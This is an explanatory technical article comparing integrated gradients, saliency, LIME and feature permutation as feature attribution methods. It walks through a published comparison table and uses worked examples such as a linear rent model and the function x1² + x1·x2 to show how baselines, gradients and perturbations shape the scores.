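# Integrated Gradients, Saliency, LIME and Feature Permutation Compared on Gradients, Completeness and Randomness

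## What the four methods are for and what the table says about them

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a machine-learning model's output. The model takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a prediction. For example, it might take the pixels of a photograph and return a score for "dog", or take a flat's floor area and number of balconies and return an expected rent. An attribution gives each feature a score for its part in the output. Developers use these scores to find faults in a model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes another use, in which a doctor receives a network's diagnosis along with the part of the scan that led to it.

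Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute the scores, and two methods often disagree about the same prediction (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Four of the best known are integrated gradients (IG), saliency, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and feature permutation. IG and saliency use the slopes of the model's output, while LIME and feature permutation use the model's outputs on altered inputs. A small table by Florian Peter Busch, Matej Zečević, Kristian Kersting and Devendra Singh Dhami marks which properties each of the four methods has.

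### Scores, baselines and slopes

F is the model and x = (x1, …, xn) is its input, so F(x) is the prediction, a single number. If the model has several outputs, such as one score per type of animal, the user picks one to explain.

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution relative to a second input, the baseline x′, because people assign blame by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. A neural network can't be run with a pixel missing, so the user supplies an input that represents absence, usually a black image for image models. Sundararajan and colleagues also advise checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, because the scores then add up to roughly the prediction itself and the reader can mostly ignore the baseline.

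Other baselines are common, and Sarpong and Commey list a vector of zeros, the average of the data, a row drawn from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. The choice can change the scores completely, as their small example shows. The model multiplies two features, F = x1·x2, and the input is (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature a score of 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1, since only the second feature differs from the baseline. Both results are correct because each compares the input with a different baseline.

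The other idea is the partial derivative, written ∂F/∂xi, which is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount and every other feature stays fixed. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives at a point. Suppose a model predicts monthly rent as F = 12·x1 + 50·x2, where x1 is the floor area in square metres and x2 is the number of balconies. The partial derivatives are 12 and 50. A flat of 60 square metres with one balcony gets a predicted rent of 770, of which floor area contributes 720 and the balcony 50. Floor area accounts for far more of this flat's rent even though balconies have the larger partial derivative, so which feature "matters more" depends on which of these two measures is meant.

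Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly inspect the products of coefficient and feature value in linear models like this one, and treat the gradient as a deep network's natural counterpart to the coefficients. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, but a deep network's slopes vary from input to input, so a partial derivative holds only at the point where it is calculated.

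### One prediction or a whole dataset

*VARSHAP* (2025) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global explanations, which give each feature a single score for the whole model and show which features have the most influence on average. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats the coefficients of a linear model as its global attribution and the coefficients multiplied by the feature values as its local one. In the rent model, the global scores are then 12 and 50 for every flat, and the local scores for one flat are 720 and 50. Local and global scores can differ greatly. For example, a private swimming pool may dominate the predicted rent of the one flat that has it but have little influence on average across a city.

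Saliency, IG and LIME are local methods, but feature permutation was originally global. Its usual form, which goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests, shuffles one feature's values between the rows of a dataset and records how much the model's error rises. *Regional Explanations* (2026) classifies LIME as local and cites Breiman's work among the foundations of global methods. To compare all four methods in one table, Busch and his co-authors built a variant of feature permutation that scores a single input, and the table's marks for feature permutation apply to that variant. This report calls the two forms dataset feature permutation and single-input feature permutation.

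Both local and global attributions describe the model, not the world, which is why Sarpong and Commey keep attribution separate from causal analysis. If balconies are more common in expensive neighbourhoods, the rent model may rely on them heavily. A high score for the balcony would reflect that reliance, but a landlord could not use it to predict how much adding a balcony would earn.

### Where the table comes from

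The table first appeared in *Attributions Beyond Neural Networks* (Busch, Zečević and colleagues, 2022), a preprint on explaining linear programs. A linear program is the problem of choosing non-negative numbers x1, …, xn that minimize a linear function, cᵀx, and satisfy a set of linear constraints, Ax ≤ b.

Linear programs arise in planning staff rosters and energy systems, and solvers find the best plan even when there are very many variables. But a solver's answer doesn't show how each number in a given plan affects, say, whether the plan breaks a limit. Attribution methods produce scores of roughly that sort, but most were developed in work on neural networks. So the researchers trained networks to reproduce chosen facts about a linear program, such as whether a plan is feasible, and applied the four methods to those networks. They ran the methods with Captum, which *Captum* (2020) introduces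 as an interpretability library for the neural network framework PyTorch.

The full table has two halves. One grades the authors' ways of turning a linear program into a learning task, and has no bearing here. The other grades the attribution methods:

| Property | IG | Saliency | Feature permutation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | ✓ | ✓ | × | × |
| Perturbation-based | × | × | ✓ | ✓ |
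| Completeness | ✓ | × | × | × |
| Randomness | × | × | ✓ | ✓ |
| Neighborhoodness (graded) | × | ✓✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Directedness | × | ✓ | × | ✓ |

The journal version, *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* (Busch, Zečević and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025 with more experiments, including one on a linear program with 10,000 variables. Its table has the same marks as in 2022, and its definitions of the properties differ only in a fuller example for directedness. It adds that the four methods were chosen because they are well known and rest on different principles.

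### What the marks mean

Busch and colleagues define the first four properties in a sentence or so each. A method is *gradient-based* if it relies on calculating gradients. It is *perturbation-based* if it uses perturbations, meaning changes to the input, to generate data around the input point. *Completeness* holds if the method relies on a baseline x′ and the scores satisfy

a1 + a2 + … + an = F(x) − F(x′).

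*Randomness* applies if the calculation involves chance. According to the paper, a user can reduce the effect of chance by taking more samples, which takes more computing time.

The wording of these short definitions decides some of the marks. The paper states that it follows the definition of attribution by Sundararajan and colleagues, but it leaves out the baseline, so attribution depends only on the model and the input. Its definition of completeness then includes the baseline as a condition. The form of Saliency used in the paper has no baseline, so it gets a cross whatever its scores add up to. Randomness is also marked yes or no, so a method whose scores vary in the fourth decimal place gets the same tick as one whose scores change sign between runs.

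The gradient, perturbation and randomness rows also divide the methods the same way, with IG and saliency on one side and feature permutation and LIME on the other. This pattern doesn't hold for every method. According to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, Gradient SHAP, another method in the library, takes gradients at randomly chosen points after adding random noise to the input, so it would get a tick for both gradients and randomness. Among the table's first four rows, only completeness separates IG from saliency, and none separates feature permutation from LIME.

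A method has directedness if the sign of a feature's score shows whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the output. Busch and colleagues add this property and one other themselves, and they propose directedness as the main difference between saliency and LIME on one side and their version of feature permutation on the other. IG also gets a cross for directedness in the table. The sign of an IG score depends partly on whether the feature lies above or below its baseline, so the sign alone does not give the direction.

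The paper's other addition, neighborhoodness, is defined in the text as how large a region around the input a method takes into account, but the ticks in the table run against this definition. The caption gives IG the least neighborhoodness because the path from the baseline to the input can be very long, and saliency has two ticks because it always considers a smaller area than the two perturbation methods. More ticks therefore mean a smaller region. Elsewhere, the paper describes saliency as having a very small neighborhoodness, which fits the definition and not the ticks. The 2025 version keeps all of this. The row makes sense if read as a grade for how closely a method keeps to the input.

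"Local" can mean that a method explains one prediction, or that its scores depend only on how the model behaves near the input. IG is local only in the first sense, because its scores depend on the model's behavior all the way back to the baseline. *VARSHAP* cites a proof that, for piecewise linear models, IG can give arbitrarily different scores for two models that behave identically near the input but differ further away. Whether that is a defect depends on what the user wants to know. The model's behavior between the baseline and the input matters for explaining why a prediction differs from a reference case, but not for working out what a small change to the input would do.

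The ticks and crosses sort the methods by how they compute their scores and what form the scores take, so having more ticks does not make a method better. The first two rows could hardly rank the methods anyway, since meeting the criterion for one means failing the other. Busch and colleagues do not treat the crosses as faults either. They observe that at a point where the model's output peaks, saliency gives a score of zero, while feature permutation's score reflects that any change to the feature lowers the output. They grant that one might well prefer feature permutation there, despite its cross for directedness.

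Other tables classify methods and properties differently. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists IG's type as "Gradient" and has a separate column for whether a method requires a baseline. Sarpong and Commey compare many more methods against more axioms, and grade each axiom as satisfied, satisfied under conditions, not satisfied, or not applicable to this kind of output. A table with only ticks and crosses can't show that a method has a property in one implementation but lacks it in another.

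### A running example

A function small enough to work through by hand is enough to check most of the marks. The one used from here on is

F(x1, x2) = x1² + x1·x2,

with the input x = (2, 1) and the baseline x′ = (0, 0). At the input F equals 4 + 2 = 6, and at the baseline it equals 0, so the output rises by 6 between them.

Each term causes a different difficulty. The product x1·x2 contributes 2 of the 6 and vanishes if either feature is zero. The formula doesn't determine how much of that 2 belongs to each feature, so a method that divides up the whole 6 needs its own rule for splitting it. The square makes F curve, so its slope in the x1 direction is different at (2, 1) and (0, 0). The result therefore depends on whether a method takes the slope at the input, averages it along the path from the baseline, or estimates it from a cloud of altered copies of the input. Because the formula is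 known exactly and involves no training or data, disagreements among the four methods about this function cannot be due to the model.

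## How saliency and integrated gradients use derivatives

Saliency and IG both calculate a feature's score from partial derivatives of the model's output. Saliency takes the derivatives only at the input. IG averages them along a line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each average by the feature's input value minus its baseline value. The methods can therefore give the same feature different scores, even ones with opposite signs.

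### Saliency

The saliency score of feature i is the slope of the output in the direction of that feature:

SALi(x) = ∂F/∂xi, taken at the input x.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to image classifiers. They wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score for one class, such as "dog". A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of the pixels, as a linear model's would be. Close to any one image, however, a weighted sum plus a constant approximates it, and the weights are the partial derivatives at that image. Mathematicians call this the first-order Taylor expansion:

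F(z) ≈ F(x) + Σi (∂F/∂xi)·(zi − xi), for z near x.

In the running example, F = x1² + x1·x2, the partial derivatives are 2·x1 + x2 and x1. At the input (2, 1), the saliency scores are therefore (5, 2), and the linear approximation is 6 + 5(z1 − 2) + 2(z2 − 1). If x1 rises from 2 to 2.1, the approximation gives 6.5, and the true output is 6.51. If x1 rises to 3, it gives 11 instead of 12. At the baseline (0, 0), it gives −6 instead of 0. Saliency scores are accurate for small changes but can be very misleading for large ones.

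The method is also fast. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients during training, works back through the network's layers from output to input, multiplying their derivatives. One backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel, however many there are. Methods that alter features and rerun the model slow down as the number of features grows, and can take hours for a single image, according to *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017).

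Simonyan and colleagues offer a second interpretation of the derivative. The pixels with the largest derivatives are the ones that need to change least to change the class score most, and they expected these pixels to lie on the object. They tested this in a 2013 image-recognition contest, where entrants had to draw a box around the object. Because a saliency map may pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, they used a colour-based segmentation program to extend the highlighted area to the rest before drawing the box. Their network had learned from image labels alone, and its top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from object positions.

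### Signed and absolute scores

The formula above gives a signed score, and the sign shows the direction of the feature's effect. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the sign by taking the absolute value of each derivative. For colour images, they kept the largest value across a pixel's three colour channels. This is enough to locate an object, but it hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class. Ancona and colleagues left saliency out of their comparison of methods for this reason.

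The attribution libraries Captum and Xplique still compute saliency as the absolute gradient. Captum, which Busch and colleagues used, does so by default but lets users switch the absolute value off. Xplique also takes the maximum over the colour channels.

The tick for directedness in the comparison table therefore applies only to signed saliency. Captum's default setting lacks this property. It gives the models F = x and F = −x the same score of 1 at every input, so the score doesn't show which way the output moves. Busch and colleagues define saliency by the signed derivative and report negative scores, so they presumably switched the default off.

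### Saturation

A slope at one point can miss a large effect. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one variable,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z), a standard building block of neural networks, equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output f is 0 at x = 0, rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1, and stays at 1 from then on. Suppose the input is x = 2 and the baseline is 0. The output has risen by 1 between them, and x is the only feature, so x must be responsible for the whole rise. But the function is flat at x = 2, and saliency gives x a score of 0.

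This is called saturation. The feature has already had its full effect, so changing it slightly doesn't change the output. The score of 0 correctly describes small changes around x = 2, but it doesn't explain why the output is 1 and not 0. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a failure of the method because they hold that if the input and the baseline differ only in one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. They report that in practice this failure makes gradients focus on irrelevant features.

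One of the linear-program networks learned to output 1 for a feasible plan and 0 for an infeasible one, so the correct output is flat everywhere except at the border between the two. The network replaced the jump at the border with a very steep slope. Busch and colleagues found extreme saliency scores very close to the border, and scores below 0.01 for the two plans they examined in a program with five variables. They consider the small scores usable because the network's output was not perfectly flat and the ratios between the scores still carried information. If the network had learned the task perfectly, the scores for both plans would have been zero.

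### Integrated gradients

IG avoids the problem by collecting slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. The score of feature i is

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα.

The first factor, xi − x′i, is the change in feature i from the baseline to the input. In the second factor, α runs from 0 to 1, and x′ + α(x − x′) is the point a fraction α of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input. α = 0 gives the baseline, α = 1/2 the midpoint and α = 1 the input. The integral is the average slope in the direction of feature i over all these points, so the IG score is the change in the feature multiplied by this average slope.

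A computer replaces the integral with a sum, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a baseline x′.
2. Place m evenly spaced points on the line from x′ to x.
3. Calculate the gradient of the output at each point, with one backward pass per point.
4. Average the m partial derivatives for each feature.
5. Multiply each average by the feature's change, xi − x′i.

Sundararajan and colleagues find that between 20 and 300 points are usually enough, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network whose output curves strongly. *Playing the network backward* (2026), a recent comparison of attribution methods on images, uses 50 points in one setting of IG and 100 in another. IG therefore takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as saliency, but the number of passes does not depend on the number of features, and a GPU can process many points at once.

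In the saturation example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its IG score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

In the running example, the point at fraction α of the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) is (2α, α). The slopes there are 2·(2α) + α = 5α for the first feature and 2α for the second. Since α averages 1/2 along the line, the average slopes are 5/2 and 1. Multiplying them by the changes in the features, 2 and 1, gives IG scores of (5, 1).

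The second feature, x2, scores 2 under saliency and 1 under IG. It appears only in the product x1·x2, so the output's slope with respect to x2 equals x1. Saliency uses the slope at the input, where x1 is 2. IG averages the slope along the line from the baseline to the input, and since x1 grows from 0 to 2 along that line, the average is 1. The product contributes 2 to the output, which IG splits equally between the two features. The first feature also gets all 4 from the square, for a total of 5.

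The split is equal because the path is a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that other paths between the same two points give different scores. If x1 moves from 0 to 2 before x2 moves, the scores are (4, 2). If x2 moves first, they are (6, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path and the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike.

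The first feature scores 5 under both methods by coincidence. Saliency's 5 is a rate, the output gained per unit of x1, and IG's 5 is an amount of output. In the rent model, saliency gives floor area a score of 12 for every flat, while IG with a baseline of zeros gives it 720 for the flat of 60 square metres. If someone converts the floor area to square feet, its saliency score falls to about 1.1, since a square foot adds much less rent than a square metre, but its IG score is still 720. A ranking of features by saliency therefore depends on their units. This matters little for pixels, which share a scale, but a great deal for a table of ages, incomes and distances. Ancona and colleagues call scores like saliency's local and scores like IG's global, even though both explain a single prediction.

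### Gradient times input

A third method lies between the two. Gradient times input multiplies each partial derivative at the input by the feature's value:

xi × ∂F/∂xi.

On a linear model such as the rent model, this gives the same scores as IG with a baseline of zeros, because the slopes never change.

On the running example, gradient × input gives (2 × 5, 1 × 2) = (10, 2), double the IG scores. Both slopes of this function grow in proportion to the distance from zero along the line, so each slope at the end of the line is twice its average. The scores add up to 12, although the output is 6. Multiplying by the input doesn't solve the saturation problem either, because at x = 2 the saturated network's score is 2 × 0 = 0.

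According to Ancona and colleagues, researchers first proposed gradient times input to sharpen heat maps. They add that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the original image, since multiplying by the pixel values copies the image's outlines into the map. IG with a black baseline also multiplies by the pixel values, so an IG map can look convincing for the same reason. Sundararajan and colleagues compared IG maps with maps of gradient times input. Both methods multiplied by the pixel values, so the difference came from IG's averaging of the slopes. They judged that IG better reflected the distinctive features of the images, but they based this on looking at a selection of pictures.

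### What the sign of a score means

The model f(x) = −x outputs 1 at the input x = −1 and 0 at the baseline x = 0. Its slope is −1 everywhere, so saliency gives −1. IG multiplies this slope by the feature's change from the baseline, which is also −1, and gives (−1 − 0) × (−1) = +1.

Both signs are correct. Saliency is negative because increasing x would lower the output. IG is positive because the output is higher at x = −1 than at the baseline, x = 0. A reader who increased x because IG is +1 would lower the output, so the table lists IG as lacking directedness.

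The reversal happens only when a feature lies below its baseline, and in many applications no feature does. So although IG lacks directedness in general, its signs can still show direction when the baseline is the lowest possible value of every feature. Pixels can't be darker than black, so with a black baseline every pixel's change is zero or positive, and a non-zero IG score has the same sign as the average slope. The experiments on linear programs are similar, because the variables of a linear program can't be negative and Busch and colleagues mostly used a baseline of zeros. In their program with 10,000 variables, the features that help to satisfy a constraint got high positive scores, as they would from a directed method.

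Even then, the direction is an average over the whole line and may be wrong at the input. For f(x) = 4x − x² at x = 3 with baseline 0, IG gives +3 because the output is 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input. But the function peaks at x = 2, and its slope at the input is −2, so raising x further would lower the output. The saliency score is negative, which is the correct sign at the input. Busch and colleagues' definition of directedness allows the increase to be "local or over a larger interval", and the positive sign is right over the interval from 0 to 3.

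### Choosing a baseline

With a baseline of zeros, IG divides the full rent of 770 for the flat of 60 square metres with one balcony. Suppose instead the baseline is an average flat with 50 square metres and half a balcony, for which the model predicts 625. IG then attributes 12 × 10 = 120 to floor area and 50 × 0.5 = 25 to the balcony. These scores explain why this flat costs 145 more than the average one, which is probably closer to what a tenant wants to know.

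Besides the usual black image, *Captum* lists white and the average of black and white as common baselines for images. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an image of random noise equally valid, but expect black to give cleaner outlines. They also warn that an output near zero is not enough to make a good baseline, because a baseline should contain no signal. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" was zero. If this image were the baseline for explaining an elephant picture, the attribution scores would contain traces of the altered photograph.

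IG gives a score of zero to any feature whose value equals its baseline, however much the model relies on it, because the formula multiplies by the feature's change from the baseline. With a black baseline, the pure black pixels of a black cat's fur therefore score zero even if the network recognises the cat by its fur. A white baseline would let those pixels receive credit but would give zero to the white pixels of a polar bear, and a grey baseline has the same problem with grey pixels.

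A zero baseline causes more trouble in tabular data, because zero means something different in every column. In housing data, zero balconies is an ordinary value that represents absence well, but a flat can't have zero square metres, and the line from that baseline to the input passes through flats of one and two square metres. A linear model has the same slope everywhere. A neural network wasn't trained on such tiny flats, so its slopes there could be almost anything, and IG includes them in the average. Many developers also subtract the average from each column before training, which makes a baseline of zeros the average row.

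A baseline of zeros also favours features with large values, as Busch and colleagues noticed in their program with 10,000 variables. A feature with half the effect per unit of another still gets the higher score if its value is more than twice as far from zero. This is reasonable when zero means absence, but not when zero is an arbitrary point on a scale.

Busch and colleagues also describe a case where a baseline of zeros is meaningful but not clearly the best choice. A craftswoman has limited time and wood, and divides her day between building tables and carving wooden horses. The model's output is the amount of work a plan wastes, measured as the distance from that plan to the nearest of several candidate plans that could be optimal. With a baseline of zeros, she compares each plan with doing nothing, and if a plan has only tables, the tables get the whole score. She could instead use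 one of the candidate plans, where no work is wasted, as the baseline, but she would have to choose between candidates that give different scores. The researchers conclude that the right baseline is "often not obvious". Saliency doesn't need a baseline, so the user avoids this decision, but the scores then have no reference case.

### Words and language models

Text needs one more step, because a derivative measures the effect of a small change in a number, and words can't change by small amounts. A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. Saliency and IG take derivatives with respect to these numbers, which can vary continuously. Each token then has hundreds or thousands of scores, one for each number in its embedding, and the user combines them into a single score. With IG, people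 usually add them up, which keeps the total across all tokens the same. With saliency, they often take the overall size of the gradient, which again removes the sign.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. They concede that it isn't a valid input, since no word has that embedding, but argue that it represents a word of no importance because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Most of the points between zero and a real word's embedding don't correspond to a word either, so, as with the tiny flats, IG averages the model's slopes at inputs unlike any in the training data.

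A model that writes text also has many outputs, and the user has to choose one number to explain. For the translation network, Sundararajan and colleagues took the probability of each output token in turn and attributed it to the input tokens. In the baseline, they kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence and set every other embedding to zero. Most of the attribution for the German "und" went to "and", and most of the attribution for "Morgen" went to "morning". IG also showed that a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for wrongly treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

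Gradient methods for text are now part of standard software. Captum's *API Reference* lists a class for gradient attribution in large language models, which produce text one token at a time, as the translation network did. The choice of baseline is still open. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase of the sentence as one option. A paraphrase is real text, unlike a row of zeros, but any token in the same position in both versions has the same embedding and gets a score of zero. The scores therefore explain only the effect of the changed wording.

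## How LIME and feature permutation use altered inputs

LIME and feature permutation change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. LIME changes several features at once and fits a simple model to the results, while feature permutation changes one feature at a time and records the change in output. The scores from both methods depend heavily on how the inputs are altered.

### How LIME works

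Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016 in *Why Should I Trust You?*. A complicated model may behave simply in a small region around one input, so LIME imitates it there with a model that a person can read, usually a linear one:

g(z′) = w0 + w1·z′1 + … + wd·z′d.

The weights w1, …, wd are the scores, and the intercept w0 is a constant that belongs to no feature. The linear model takes z′ instead of z because it may use simpler features than the original model. For example, a network that classifies photographs takes thousands of pixel values, while the linear model may take a few dozen image regions, each either visible or hidden.

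LIME chooses the weights that minimise

Σk π(zk)·(F(zk) − g(z′k))² + Ω(g).

Here z1, z2, … are altered copies of the input, and z′k describes copy zk in the simpler features. The squared term measures how far the linear model's output is from the original model's output on that copy. The factor π(zk) is larger for copies closer to the original input, so errors there count for more. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. It may grow with the size of the weights or with the number of nonzero weights, and penalizing the number keeps the explanation short.

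The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose features that a person can understand, such as the words of a sentence.
2. Draw altered copies of the input at random.
3. Run the original model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its distance from the input.
5. Fit the linear model with the penalty, and report its weights as the scores.

The fourth step can have less effect than expected. By default, Captum uses π = exp(−d²/2), where d is one minus the cosine of the angle between the copy and the original input. If hidden features are set to zero, d ranges from 0 for an unaltered copy to 1 for a copy with everything hidden, so π ranges from 1 to 0.61. An entirely black image then gets more than half the weight of the original photograph, so the fit is not very local.

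### Hiding features and changing numbers

LIME can alter an input by hiding some of its features or by changing its values slightly. Captum's *Lime* describes a class for each approach. The class called Lime keeps some features at their original values and sets the rest to a baseline, which is zero unless the user chooses another. By default, each feature has an equal chance of being kept or replaced, so a typical altered copy of a photograph has about half its regions blacked out. The more general class, LimeBase, accepts any rule for altering the input, and Captum's example adds random noise to every value.

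Hiding features works well for images and text. Captum's *Image and Text Classification LIME* explains an image classifier using test photographs already divided into objects and background, and treats these areas as the features. In a sentence, the features can be the words. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a readable sentence, and the change in the model's output shows the word's effect. Small numerical changes make no sense for words, but they suit measurements such as temperature or floor area.

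The two ways of altering inputs measure different things, as the running example F = x1² + x1·x2 shows. Suppose LIME uses four copies of the input (2, 1), made either by hiding features behind a baseline of zero or by changing both numbers by 0.1:

| Copy with hidden features | Output | Copy with changed numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 6 | (2.1, 1.1) | 6.72 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | (2.1, 0.9) | 6.30 |
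| (0, 1) | 0 | (1.9, 1.1) | 5.70 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1.9, 0.9) | 5.32 |

Each value of one feature occurs equally often with each value of the other, so the sample is balanced. With no penalty and all copies counting equally, the best linear fit then gives each feature a weight equal to the average output at its higher value minus the average output at its lower value, divided by the difference between the two values.

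When LIME hides features, that distance is 1, the step from off to on. The average output is 5 with x1 on and 0 with x1 off, so x1 scores 5. The average output is 3 with x2 on and 2 with x2 off, so x2 scores 1. When LIME changes the feature values instead, the average outputs for x1 are 6.51 and 5.51, and dividing their difference by 0.2 gives a score of 5. The averages for x2 are 6.21 and 5.81, and the same division gives a score of 2.

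Hiding features therefore gives (5, 1), the same as IG with a baseline of zeros, and changing the numbers gives (5, 2), the same as saliency. Captum's default distance weights would change (5, 1) only slightly, to about (5.1, 1.2). Hiding doesn't match IG exactly for every function. For x1²·x2 at (1, 1), hiding gives each feature 1/2, while IG gives them 2/3 and 1/3. But hiding, like IG, compares the input with a baseline and gives each feature an amount of the output, while small numerical changes give rates of change, as saliency does.

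LIME's tick for directedness in the comparison table is therefore correct only if LIME changes the values of features rather than hiding them. For the model f(x) = −x at x = −1, hiding the feature gives an attribution of +1, as IG does, while slightly changing its value gives −1, as saliency does.

### The version of LIME behind the table

The marks in the table apply to a LIME that changes numbers. Busch and colleagues draw copies around the input, up to a maximum change that they set, and fit them with ridge regression, a linear fit whose penalty is the sum of the squared weights. The formula in their journal version chooses the weights that minimise

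Σk (F(zk) − w·zk)² + Σi wi²,

where w·zk stands for w1·zk1 + … + wn·zkn. Two parts of the usual procedure are missing from it: the distance weights π and the intercept w0.

Leaving out the intercept changes the weights a lot, because the linear model then has to give 0 when all features are 0, and its weights must account for the whole output, not just its changes. On the four copies with changed numbers, a fit without an intercept or a penalty gives weights of about (2.6, 0.8) instead of (5, 2). Making the changes to the input smaller doesn't help, because the weights multiplied by the features still have to add up to about 6 at the input (2, 1).

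The experiments were probably run with an intercept. Busch and colleagues found that LIME's maps looked more like saliency's as they made smaller changes to the input, which would not generally happen in a fit without an intercept. Captum's example of LIME with ridge regression also uses the Python library scikit-learn for the fit, which includes an intercept unless the user turns it off.

It is less clear whether the experiments used distance weights. LimeBase requires a function that weights each copy, but that function can return the same weight every time, and neither version of the paper mentions a weighting function. Distance weights probably matter little when the changes are small. With changes of 0.1 in two features, Captum's default kernel gives every copy a weight of 0.99 or more.

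The size of the changes matters far more. Sarpong and Commey list the distribution of the altered inputs among the choices that users of attribution methods rarely see, and they describe it as choosing which neighbourhood counts as local. The saturated network from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), shows the effect of size at x = 2. Copies at 1.5 and 2.5 both output 1, so LIME gives a score of 0, as saliency does. Copies at 0 and 4 output 0 and 1, so LIME's score is 1/4. Larger changes reach the part of the function where x still affects the output, but the score then no longer describes the function's behaviour near the input.

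Using the same maximum change for every feature also assumes that the features share a scale. This is reasonable for a plan whose entries are all amounts of work. In a table of flats, however, adding 0.1 barely changes the floor area but gives an impossible number of balconies.

### Dataset feature permutation

Breiman introduced dataset feature permutation for random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici generalised it to any model in 2019. It needs a dataset with the correct answers, called labels, and has four steps:

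1. Measure the model's average error on the dataset.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature between the rows, and leave everything else in place.
3. Measure the error again, and subtract the first error from the second.
4. Put the values back, and do the same for the next feature.

If X is the table of inputs, y the list of labels and L the average error, the score of feature j is

PIj = L(y, F(X with column j shuffled)) − L(y, F(X)).

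macroforecast's *permutation_importance*, part of the documentation of a forecasting library, gives this formula for rows outside the training data and by default averages it over ten shuffles. Using new rows prevents a feature from scoring highly only because the model memorised its values.

Suppose the labels follow y = 2·x1 + x2 and the model has learned this rule, so its error is zero. The dataset has four rows, and each feature takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Reversing the x1 column to 3, 2, 1, 0 changes its values by 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the predictions change by twice as much, or 6, 2, −2 and −6. The squared errors are 36, 4, 4 and 36, and their mean is 20. Reversing x2 instead changes the predictions by 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the mean squared error is 5.

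The scores are therefore 20 and 5. The ratio is four to one, although the coefficient of x1 is only twice that of x2, because squaring the errors also squares the ratio. With the mean absolute error, the scores would be 4 and 2. Reversing these values gives the highest squared-error scores of any shuffle. Over all 24 possible orders, including the original, those scores average 10 and 2.5.

The sign of the importance score differs between libraries. The pseudocode in Captum's *Feature Permutation* subtracts the new error from the original one, so the features in this example would score −20 and −5. The more important feature would then have the lower score.

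The feature permutation score measures how much a feature helps the model predict correctly, so a model can rely heavily on a feature that scores about zero. For example, a rent model might add a few euros for every unit of the flat's door number, which is unrelated to the true rent. Every prediction then depends on the door number. Shuffling the door numbers changes the errors for individual flats, but the average size of the errors stays about the same, so the feature scores about zero.

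### Single-input feature permutation

One row can't be shuffled, and Captum's code stops with an error if a user tries. To score a single input, Busch and colleagues therefore create a second row themselves:

1. Make one randomly altered copy of the input, within the maximum change.
2. Treat the input and the copy as a dataset of two rows.
3. Swap the values of feature i between the two rows.
4. Run the model on the changed input, and subtract the new output from the original output. Ignore the score of the copy.
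5. Repeat this with ten different copies, and average the results.

If x̃i(j) is the value of feature i in copy number j, the score is

FPi(x) = (1/10)·Σj [F(x) − F(x1, …, x̃i(j), …, xn)].

The swap happens every time, because Captum's code reshuffles until the order changes, and two rows have only one other order. The copy may differ from the input in every feature, but each swap moves only one of the copy's values into the input.

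This variant doesn't need labels because it compares two outputs without checking whether either is correct. Captum's permutation class supports this use, but according to Captum, scores from plain outputs may not be meaningful.

In the running example, suppose both features change by plus or minus 0.1 in each copy, with equal probability. If x1 rises to 2.1, the output rises from 6 to 6.51, a difference of −0.51. If x1 falls to 1.9, the output falls to 5.51, a difference of +0.49, so the average is −0.01. For x2, the differences are −0.2 and +0.2, which cancel. The expected scores are therefore (−0.01, 0), but a single run of ten copies will usually give different scores because the rises and falls rarely balance.

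LIME gives (5, 2) for changes of the same size. Raising x1 by 0.1 changes the output by about half a unit, so a feature with a low score from single-input permutation can still have a sizeable effect. The score is close to zero because the output rises on one side of the input about as much as it falls on the other. The remainder comes from the function's curvature, here the term x1², and is proportional to the square of the size of the change. The expected score of x1 is −1 with changes of 1, and −0.0001 with changes of 0.01.

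Because a linear model has no curvature, the model 2·x1 + x2 has expected scores of (0, 0) at every input under the single-input variant, although it scored 20 and 5 under dataset permutation. Dataset permutation measures how much the accuracy of all predictions depends on a feature's values being in the right rows, while the single-input variant measures whether the output at one input is higher or lower than the average output after small changes to the feature. We can therefore infer little about one from a result about the other, even though they share an algorithm.

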